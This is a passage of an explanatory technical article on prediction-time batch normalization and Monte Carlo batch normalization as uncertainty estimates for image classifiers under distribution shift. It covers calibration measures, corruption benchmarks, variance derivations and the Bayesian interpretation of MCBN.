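# Prediction-Time Batch Normalization as an Uncertainty Estimate for Image Classifiers under Distribution Shift

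## Batch normalization, confidence and shifted images

Many neural networks use batch normalization, which rescales their internal signals using a mean and variance computed over a batch of examples. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the technique to speed up training, and showed that an image classifier using it could match its earlier accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Engineers normally freeze the mean and variance after training. Prediction-time batch normalization instead recomputes them from the images being classified, so the prediction for one image can depend on the others in its batch. A related technique, Monte Carlo batch normalization (MCBN), classifies the same image many times, each time using the mean and variance of a different random batch of training images.

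Researchers have proposed both techniques as ways to estimate uncertainty with little computation, so that users can judge how far to trust a given prediction. These estimates are most needed when the images differ from the training images, because classifiers then make more mistakes and often stay confident in them.

### From pixels to class probabilities

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one probability per class. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, the activations, which are high wherever the local patch resembles the filter's pattern. The grid from one filter is a channel. Later layers apply further filters to these channels, and the last layer condenses the result into one score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

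$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence is the highest of the three probabilities, 67%. Softmax does not guarantee that answers given with 67% confidence are right 67% of the time. The classifier also cannot answer "none of these", because the three probabilities must sum to one.

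Each training step takes a random batch of labelled images and adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability it assigns to the correct labels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe how this tends to make large networks overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still improve its training score by raising its confidence.

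### The normalization step

Batch normalization sits between layers and treats each channel separately. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, give the mean and variance for image networks. For channel $c$ they are

$$\mu_c = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_V}{V}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{(x_1-\mu_c)^2 + \dots + (x_V-\mu_c)^2}{V}$$

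where $x_1, \dots, x_V$ are all the activations of the channel across the batch. Their number is $V = N \times H \times W$, with $N$ the number of images in the batch and $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the channel's grid. A batch of 128 images with a 32 × 32 grid thus supplies 131,072 values for each mean. The layer then replaces every activation $x$ in the channel with

$$y = \gamma_c\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c$$

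The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable when the variance is close to zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$ along with its weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added these parameters because a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every channel would restrict what the next layer can represent. With suitable values of $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, the network can undo the normalization. For example, in a channel with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, an activation of 7 normalizes to 1.5, and a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 then turn it into 4.

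During training, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$, the batch statistics, come from the current batch. Averages over the whole training set would be more exact, but the weights change at every step, so the network would have to process the whole set again each time. Batch statistics also let the gradient calculation, which determines the direction to move each weight, take the normalization into account. Suppose a layer adds a constant $b$ to its activations and the normalization then subtracts the mean. If the gradient calculation treats that mean as fixed, training may increase $b$ to change the output. The mean rises by the same amount, so the output stays the same and the next step increases $b$ again. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models diverge in this way in their first experiments.

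At prediction time neither reason applies, and Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output "to depend only on the input, deterministically". They averaged the means and variances of many training batches and used those averages from then on. Most software keeps a moving average during training, and these running statistics are the standard choice at prediction time. With them the normalization becomes a fixed linear function, and a picture gets the same prediction whatever else is in the batch. Using them assumes that the channels will have roughly the same means and variances on new images as they had in training.

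### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

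$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are right, they all fall into one bin, and the ECE is the gap between accuracy and confidence, |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If the test set also held 100 predictions at 60% confidence, 60 of them right, the second bin would have no gap, and the ECE would fall to 0.10 because each bin has half the weight.

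A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Nado and colleagues note that a model can get a very low ECE by giving every class the same probability and being right only as often as chance. With ten equally common classes, such a model has 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. It has a lower ECE than the classifier with 70 right answers out of 100, though it is much less accurate.

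Two other measures, the Brier score and the log-likelihood, distinguish the two models. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. Papers usually report it with the sign reversed, as negative log-likelihood (NLL), so that lower is better for both measures. The table compares the two models, assuming the confident one spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the other nine classes.

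| Measure | 90% confident, 70% right | Even spread over ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 70% | 10% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| NLL (lower is better) | 1.42 | 2.30 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score and the log-likelihood are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. But according to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the log-likelihood can put too much weight on very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy, so it can get worse when a classifier makes more mistakes, even if its confidence falls to match its accuracy.

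ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable because the binning varies. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, Nado and colleagues used 10 or 30 depending on the dataset, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. For the Brier score, some authors divide by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues include this division in their formula, but they report scores of up to 0.747 on ten classes, which is possible only without it.

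Two further quantities need no true label. Predictive entropy, which Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, use to measure uncertainty in medical scans, is

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes have the same. Mutual information applies to methods that make several predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(S)}$ for the same image. It is the entropy of their average $\bar{p}$ minus the average of their entropies:

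$$I = H(\bar{p})-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr)$$

Suppose two predictions both give cat and dog 50% each. Each prediction has the same high entropy as their average, so the mutual information is zero. If one prediction instead gives cat 100% and the other gives dog 100%, the average is still 50–50, but all of its entropy is mutual information. Mutual information is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. A method that makes only one prediction per image can provide the entropy but not the mutual information.

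### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Papers on uncertainty use "out-of-distribution" for two situations, which Ovadia and colleagues test separately. In the first, called covariate shift, the images look different but still belong to classes the model was trained on, as when a dog is photographed in fog. The distribution of images changes, $p(x)\neq q(x)$, but the correct label for any given image does not, $p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)$. In the second, the images belong to classes absent from training, so every label the model can give is wrong. An example is a picture of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

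Covariate shift and unfamiliar images call for different behaviour, so a method can handle one well and the other badly. Under covariate shift, the classifier should still give the right label where it can, and its confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does. On unfamiliar images, low confidence is the only sensible response. Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and log-likelihood all require a true label from among the available classes, so for unfamiliar images researchers look only at confidence and entropy, or at how well these separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

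Papers still use the term "OOD" loosely. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) applies it to corrupted test images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls changed images of known classes "shifted" and uses "semantic OOD" for pictures unrelated to the task.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most experiments on covariate shift use two datasets from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Each consists of the evaluation images of an existing dataset, corrupted by algorithm, with their original labels. CIFAR-10-C is built from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet-C from ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes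 that such benchmarks change the image while keeping the task fixed.

There are 15 main types of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers could tune a model without using the main 15. They asked researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, because it is meant to test how a model performs on corruptions it was not trained on. Some later studies included extra types in their tests. Ovadia and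 colleagues used 16 types, giving 80 test sets, and Nado and colleagues used all 19, giving 95.

For ImageNet-C the headline figure is the mean corruption error (mCE). Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With $E_{s,c}$ the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

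and mCE is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over the 15 main types. AlexNet scores 100% by construction. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 76.7%. That figure is a ratio of errors, so it does not mean that ResNet-50 misclassified 76.7% of the images. The network VGG-19 scored 88.9% without batch normalization and 81.6% with it.

A model's mCE may fall simply because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, including clean ones. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that first subtracts each model's error on clean images. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on this version, slightly worse than AlexNet. Neither version takes confidence into account, so a model's mCE could improve while its calibration gets worse.

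### Temperature scaling, MC dropout and deep ensembles

Prediction-time batch normalization is usually compared with three established methods. One of them, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to maximize the log-likelihood on held-out images. With $T=2$, the 67% for "cat" in the earlier example drops to 51%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

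Dropout switches off a random part of a network's activations at each training step. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps doing this at prediction time, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the outputs. Javanbakhat and colleagues explain that its theoretical support comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2016), who interpret training with dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages over all the networks that are plausible given the training data.

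A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Training and prediction both take several times as much computation as they do for a single network.

Guo and colleagues also found that networks with batch normalization tend to be worse calibrated than networks without it. When they added it to a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy rose slightly but calibration got worse, and they could not pinpoint why. They measured this on clean test images, with batch normalization using running statistics.

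### Calibration under shift since 2019

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues published a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift, covering images, text and advertising data. For images, they trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew more severe. The table gives the median ECE across the corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceed.

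| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but lost much of its benefit under heavier corruption, probably because it sets $T$ using clean images and applies the same correction to everything. Ensembles held up best under severe corruption, and five networks gave most of the gain. The gain does not seem to come from extra size, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium and strong shift. After training on handwritten digits, most methods also gave confident answers to images from notMNIST, a dataset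 with none of the trained classes.

Later work still finds that calibration usually worsens under shift, though less in some newer architectures. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models and found that calibration error generally rose with severity on ImageNet-C. It rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which lack the usual convolutional layers. Because results on artificially corrupted images may not carry over to natural changes, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with changes such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. They still consider calibration under shift an open problem. Ensembles and starting from a large pretrained model both helped in their experiments, but measures that improved calibration on shifted images often made it worse on ordinary ones.

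The most recent figures, from Ziomek and colleagues, are mixed and cover only the highest corruption severity. For a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with batch normalization, the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.063 on clean images to 0.288 on corrupted ones, much as the 2019 results would predict. For a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, it fell from 0.058 to 0.028, but after temperature scaling it rose from 0.034 to 0.101. This would make sense if the original transformer was underconfident on clean images, so that corruption brought its accuracy down closer to its confidence. Despite the lower ECE, the transformer's predictions were worse on corrupted images, with negative log-likelihood rising from 0.84 to 3.25. Vision Transformers normalize each image separately, so there is no choice to make between batch and running statistics.

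## How the other images in a batch change a prediction

Most parts of a neural network process each image separately, even when a computer handles hundreds at once. Wu and Johnson (2021) point out in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* that batch normalization with batch statistics is the exception, because it mixes information across the batch.

### One image in two batches

In the earlier example, a channel's activation of 7 left the layer as 4 in a batch with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. If this is the network's first normalization layer, the activation is still 7 when the same image appears in another batch, because the filters before the layer process each image separately. But if the new batch has mean 4.6 and standard deviation 2.4, the activation normalizes to (7 − 4.6)/2.4 = 1 and, with the same scale of 2 and shift of 1, leaves the layer as 3.

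Suppose the last layer adds half of this value to the logit for "cat", and the first batch gives cat, dog and horse logits of 2, 1 and 0. The second batch lowers the cat logit to 1.5, and the probability of "cat" falls from 67% to 55%. If the cat logit had started at 8, the same drop would have lowered the probability only from 99.9% to 99.8%. An image that the network classifies with extreme confidence can therefore show almost no spread in its probabilities, even if its activations vary a good deal from batch to batch.

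Many networks apply ReLU after normalizing, which sets negative values to zero, so the batch statistics also affect which activations become zero. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the switching point, where the normalized value changes sign, lies a fixed number of batch standard deviations from the batch mean. With a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, the switching point is half a standard deviation below the mean. This puts it at 3.0 in the first batch and 3.4 in the second, so an activation of 3.2 stays positive after normalizing in the first batch but becomes zero in the second. According to *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022), this is why the network's decision boundary moves with each batch.

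Later normalization layers compute their statistics from activations that earlier layers have already changed, so they can partly cancel those changes. If the first layer lowers a channel by the same amount for every image in the batch, the mean in the next layer moves too, and subtracting it removes the shift. ReLU prevents full cancellation because it affects some images and not others. A formula for one unit can therefore give the size of the disturbance at one layer, but finding the spread of the final probabilities requires running the network.

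Ioffe and Szegedy found that the variation reduces overfitting during training. Validation accuracy rose by about 1% when they shuffled the data more thoroughly, so that the same images did not keep appearing together. Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, increased the variation by computing the statistics over groups of 16 images instead of 256. The accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.1% to 78.2%.

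The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) asks why anyone would want an image's classification to depend on its batch once training is over. MCBN uses the variation in predictions across batches to measure uncertainty. In prediction-time batch normalization, this variation is an accepted drawback of using statistics that fit the new images.

### The size of the effect for one unit

The calculation is simplest for a fully connected layer, where each unit has one activation per image. Assume that a unit's activations on the training images are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The batch is a random sample of $n$ training images and does not include the image to be classified, whose activation $x=\mu+z\sigma$ lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean.

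The batch mean $m$ varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. For the batch standard deviation $s$, Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced MCBN, derive the approximation

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)^4]-\sigma^4}{4\sigma^2 n}$$

where $h$ is the activation of a random training image. A Gaussian has a fourth moment of $3\sigma^4$, which reduces this to $\sigma^2/(2n)$. Now write the batch statistics as $m=\mu+\sigma a$ and $s=\sigma(1+b)$, so that $a$ and $b$ are small random errors with variances $1/n$ and $1/(2n)$. The normalized activation is

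$$\frac{x-m}{s}=\frac{z-a}{1+b}\approx z-a-zb$$

For Gaussian samples the two errors are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)\approx\frac{1}{n}+\frac{z^2}{2n}=\frac{1+z^2/2}{n}$$

An error in the batch mean shifts every image's normalized activation by the same amount, while an error in the batch standard deviation rescales the activations, which affects images far from the mean more. The table gives the standard deviation of the normalized activation across batches.

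| Batch size | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| 512 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

An activation far from the training mean varies more from batch to batch, as a useful uncertainty estimate should. But the variation also depends on the batch size, which has nothing to do with the image. An activation at $z = 8$ varies less with batches of 512 than one at $z = 2$ does with batches of 32. In whole networks, Mukhoti, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found in *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* that MCBN's estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as batches grow. For a single unit, the variation contains no information beyond $z$ and the batch size $n$, and one pass with running statistics already provides $z$.

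The approximation drops products of the two errors, so it slightly underestimates the standard deviation for small batches. For Gaussian activations and n = 32, the exact values are about 0.33 at z = 2 and 1.11 at z = 8.

Departures from the Gaussian shape can matter more. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (2018) expresses the variance of $s$ through the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a symmetric distribution with kurtosis $\kappa$, the result above becomes

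$$\frac{1+(\kappa-1)z^2/4}{n}$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of $\kappa=3$. With $\kappa=9$, the standard deviation at n = 32 and z = 8 doubles to 2.0. *Regularizing by the Variance of the Activations' Sample-Variances* (2018) claims that most of the randomness in batch normalization comes from the estimate of the variance. Averaged over all images, this is true only if the kurtosis is above 5. With Gaussian activations, the error in the mean contributes twice as much on average as the error in the variance, and the claim holds only for images more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean.

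Measurements support the Gaussian approximation for the batch mean. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018) passed many training batches through LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. The batch means closely followed a Gaussian distribution, and the variances closely followed a log-normal distribution, which is skewed to the right. Kosson and colleagues found that the noise in both the batch mean and the variance matched the Gaussian theory in a two-layer fully connected network with batches of 32.

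### Convolutional layers

In a convolutional layer, each mean is taken over $N$ images and $I = H \times W$ positions in each image. Setting $n = N \times I$ in the formula would understate the variation, because activations from the same image tend to be similar. For example, a channel that responds to grass will have high activations at many positions in a picture of a meadow.

Kosson and colleagues therefore split the variance of a channel into a part between images, $\sigma_B^2$, and a part within images, $\sigma_I^2$, scaled so that they sum to 1. In their model the variances of the batch mean and the batch variance are

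$$\mathrm{Var}(m)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{NI},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(s^2)\approx\frac{2\sigma_B^4}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_I^4}{NI}$$

The extra positions reduce only the within-image part of the variance. By the same steps as before, a normalized activation has a variance of about $\mathrm{Var}(m)+z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s^2)/4$. The table shows the resulting standard deviations for 32 images and an 8 × 8 grid.

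| Share of variance between images | z = 2 | z = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The first row is the fully connected case. Real convolutional layers fall somewhere below it, and each channel has its own share. For batches of 32 images in the 18-layer network, Kosson and colleagues had to raise the batch size in the fully connected formula to get similar noise, and they used 256. The noise also varied between layers and channels. Their model treats positions within an image as independent given the image's mean, but neighbouring positions tend to have similar activations, so the true variation is probably larger than the table suggests.

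### Training batches and test batches

So far, the image has been batched with training images. Suppose a unit's activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set, and fog raises it by 6 in every image. An image that would have produced an activation of 2 in clear weather now produces 8.

With training batches of 32, the foggy image normalizes to values around 8 and the clear version to values around 2, with standard deviations from batch to batch of about 1.0 and 0.31, respectively. The larger variation can reveal that something is unusual if it persists through the later layers. But MCBN does not correct the shift, so in every pass the next layer still receives a value far outside its training range.

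A test batch of foggy images has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, so the image's value of 8 normalizes to (8 − 6)/1 = 2. The next layer receives the same value it would have received in clear weather. Both the extreme value and the large variation, which were the warning signs, are gone. Reshuffling the foggy images into many random test batches would not restore them, because the image would still be at z = 2 relative to its batch and its normalized value would vary by only 0.31.

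*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) states that if a shift changes only the means and variances of the activations, normalizing with test statistics removes it. Real corruptions also change activations in other ways, so normalization usually corrects only part of the shift. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10-C, Nado and colleagues plotted the activations of corrupted images and found them much closer to the training range with test-batch statistics than with running statistics. Under covariate shift, losing the signal of the shift can be worthwhile, since the correct label has not changed and the later layers receive inputs closer to those seen in training.

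### Whether the image counts towards its own statistics

The variance formula assumed that the image to be classified is not part of the batch. If it is, it pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation. Let $t$ be the normalized value based on the other $n-1$ images alone. Including the image changes this to

$$\frac{t\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{n+t^2}}$$

The normalized value stays below $\sqrt{n-1}$ however large $t$ becomes. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) gives this bound for layers with one activation per image. For $n = 32$, the bound is about 5.6. An image with $t = 8$ then has a normalized value of 4.5, and one with $t = 2$ has a normalized value of 1.9.

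Including the image also makes the variation less useful as a warning sign. At n = 32, the standard deviation from batch to batch falls from about 1.0 to 0.20 for the distant image, but only from 0.31 to 0.26 for the ordinary one, so the distant image now has the smaller variation.

This detail therefore matters for MCBN, and Teye and colleagues are not entirely consistent about it. A figure caption describes random samples chosen "to accompany the query", which suggests that the query image and the samples share a batch. Their algorithm instead computes the statistics from a batch of training images, without the query image, and then applies them to that image. Qi and colleagues call the same operation a "frozen-batch map". It fixes the statistics of one reference batch at every layer, so the network becomes an ordinary function of a single image.

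It is also unclear how the running statistics should be updated. Teye and colleagues describe updating the normalization layers as in a training step, which could mean moving the running averages slightly towards the new batch. With an update weight of 0.1, that would leave only a tenth of the variation in the statistics. The library TorchUncertainty replaces the stored statistics completely, which follows the original implementation rather than the paper's wording, according to its *Source code for torch_uncertainty.post_processing.mc_batch_norm*.

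In prediction-time batch normalization, the image being classified is always part of the batch used to normalize it. Its own contribution matters little when the batch is large. With the 500-image batches that Nado and colleagues used for CIFAR-10-C, including the image changes a normalized value of 2 to 1.99. For ordinary prediction, Summers and Dinneen propose a compromise that mixes a small contribution from the image into the running statistics. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 152-layer network by up to 0.6%.

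### One pass or many

Prediction-time batch normalization, as Nado and colleagues define it, runs each test batch through the network once. Each image gets one prediction, and the confidence of that prediction serves as the uncertainty estimate. The prediction would have been somewhat different in another batch, but a single pass doesn't measure how different.

For classification with MCBN, Teye and colleagues average the class probabilities from many passes, and they give a variance formula only for regression. Others measure the spread across passes. Mukhoti and colleagues compute the mutual information from 20 passes, while *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) uses the mean of ten passes as the traffic forecast and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

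| | Prediction-time batch normalization | MCBN |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the statistics | The test batch being classified | Random training batches |
| Image included in the batch | Yes | No, in the published algorithm |
| Predictions per image | One | Many |
| Uncertainty estimate | Confidence of the one prediction | Averaged probabilities, or the spread |
| Shift shared by all test images | Largely removed if it changes only means and variances | Remains |

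In the cat example, if two MCBN passes give "cat" 67% and 55%, the averaged confidence is 61%. The entropy of the average is 0.90, but the mutual information is only 0.007 because both passes are uncertain in much the same way. The averaged prediction is therefore uncertain, but almost none of that uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information.

The two procedures are easy to confuse because both compute batch statistics at prediction time. In software, both can involve leaving the normalization layers in training mode, so the main visible difference is which images go into the batch. The literature also groups them together. For example, *MC Layer Normalization for Calibrated Uncertainty in Deep Learning* lists MC dropout and prediction-time batch normalization together as existing methods that its own module might replace, although MC dropout samples many predictions per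 image and prediction-time batch normalization makes only one.

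## Monte Carlo batch normalization and its Bayesian interpretation

MCBN gives a trained network an uncertainty estimate without changing its weights. Teye and colleagues claim that ordinary training with batch normalization already performs approximate Bayesian inference. If so, the size of the spread of MCBN's predictions measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing the training data. Otherwise, the spread may still rank images by uncertainty, but its size has no fixed interpretation.

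### The algorithm

The algorithm takes an image $x$, a number of passes $T$ and a batch size $n$.

1. Start an empty list of predictions.
2. Draw $n$ random images from the training set.
3. Run them through the network and compute the mean and standard deviation of every normalized channel.
4. Put these values into the normalization layers, classify $x$ and add the result to the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list holds $T$ predictions.
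6. Return the mean of the list as the prediction and its spread as the uncertainty.

Step 3 works through the network layer by layer, because each layer's statistics depend on how the earlier layers normalized the same batch. For regression, where the network predicts a number $y$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(y^{(t)}-\bar{y}\bigr)^2$$

The constant $1/\tau$ represents noise in the data and is the same for every input, so only the second term, the spread, can differ between inputs.

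Teye and colleagues set $n$ to the training batch size so that the statistics vary as much at prediction time as in training. With $n=32$ and $T=128$, a literal implementation processes 33 images in each pass, or 4,224 per prediction. However, the random batches do not depend on $x$, so a user can compute 128 sets of statistics once and reuse them. Each new image then requires 128 passes, compared with one for an ordinary prediction and ten for a deep ensemble of ten networks.

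Reusing the statistics also removes the need to keep the training images. A standard 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 has about 1,100 normalized channels, so 128 sets of means and standard deviations come to roughly 290,000 numbers, compared with 154 million in the training images. Teye and colleagues also suggested drawing the statistics from fitted Gaussian distributions but did not test this. Atanov and colleagues developed a similar idea, called Stochastic Batch Normalization.

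Of the six uncertainty-estimation libraries that Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) compare in *Torch-Uncertainty*, only their own includes MCBN. The library's worked example, *Training a LeNet with Monte Carlo Batch Normalization*, trains a small network on handwritten digits with batches of 128, then makes eight passes with batches of 16 to exaggerate the randomness. It shows the four digits whose probabilities vary most. All eight passes still give the same answer for two of them, so counting disagreements between passes would miss much of the variation.

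### Variational inference

Bayesian statistics treats the parameters $\omega$ of a model as uncertain. A prior $p(\omega)$ describes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid\omega)$ is the probability that a setting gives to the observed labels in the data $D$. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior $p(\omega\mid D)$. A Bayesian prediction averages over every setting, weighted by the posterior:

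$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

Suppose there are only two settings, A and B, and the prior gives each 50%. If the observed labels have a probability of 30% under A and 10% under B, the posterior is 75% for A and 25% for B. If the probability that a new image is a "cat" is 90% under A and 50% under B, the Bayesian prediction is 80%.

For a neural network the integral covers far too many settings to compute. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q_\theta(\omega)$ and adjusts $\theta$ to bring the two close together. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $q$, which is zero only when the distributions are equal. This seems to require the unknown posterior, but Bayes' rule allows the rearrangement

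$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega\mid D)\bigr)=\ln p(D)+\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\bigl[\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\omega)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is now the number of training images. Since $\ln p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ is enough. Its negative is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ favours settings that explain the labels, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. In the two-setting example, a $q$ of 50–50 gives $\mathcal{L}=1.75$, while the true posterior of 75–25 gives 1.61, the lowest possible value.

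Large datasets require two shortcuts. Each training step uses a random batch of $n$ images, and for each image it replaces the average over $q$ with a single random draw $\hat\omega_i$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)=-\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat\omega_i)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

Ordinary training of a classifier with batch normalization minimizes

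$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta,\hat\omega_i)+\Omega(\theta)$$

where $\hat\omega_i$ contains the statistics of the batch and $\Omega$ is a regularizer, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Apart from the factor $N$, the two expressions look alike. For Teye and colleagues this makes training with batch normalization "equivalent to approximate inference in Bayesian models". The equivalence depends on treating the batch statistics as parameters, on the match between the two losses, on the independence of the draws, and on finding a prior that corresponds to the regularizer.

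### Batch statistics as random parameters

Teye and colleagues use $\theta$ for the learned weights, scales and shifts, and $\omega$ for the batch means and standard deviations. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the choice of training images determines $\omega$, so drawing random batches defines a distribution $q_\theta(\omega)$. This distribution accurately describes how the statistics vary at random during training, and MCBN reproduces that variation.

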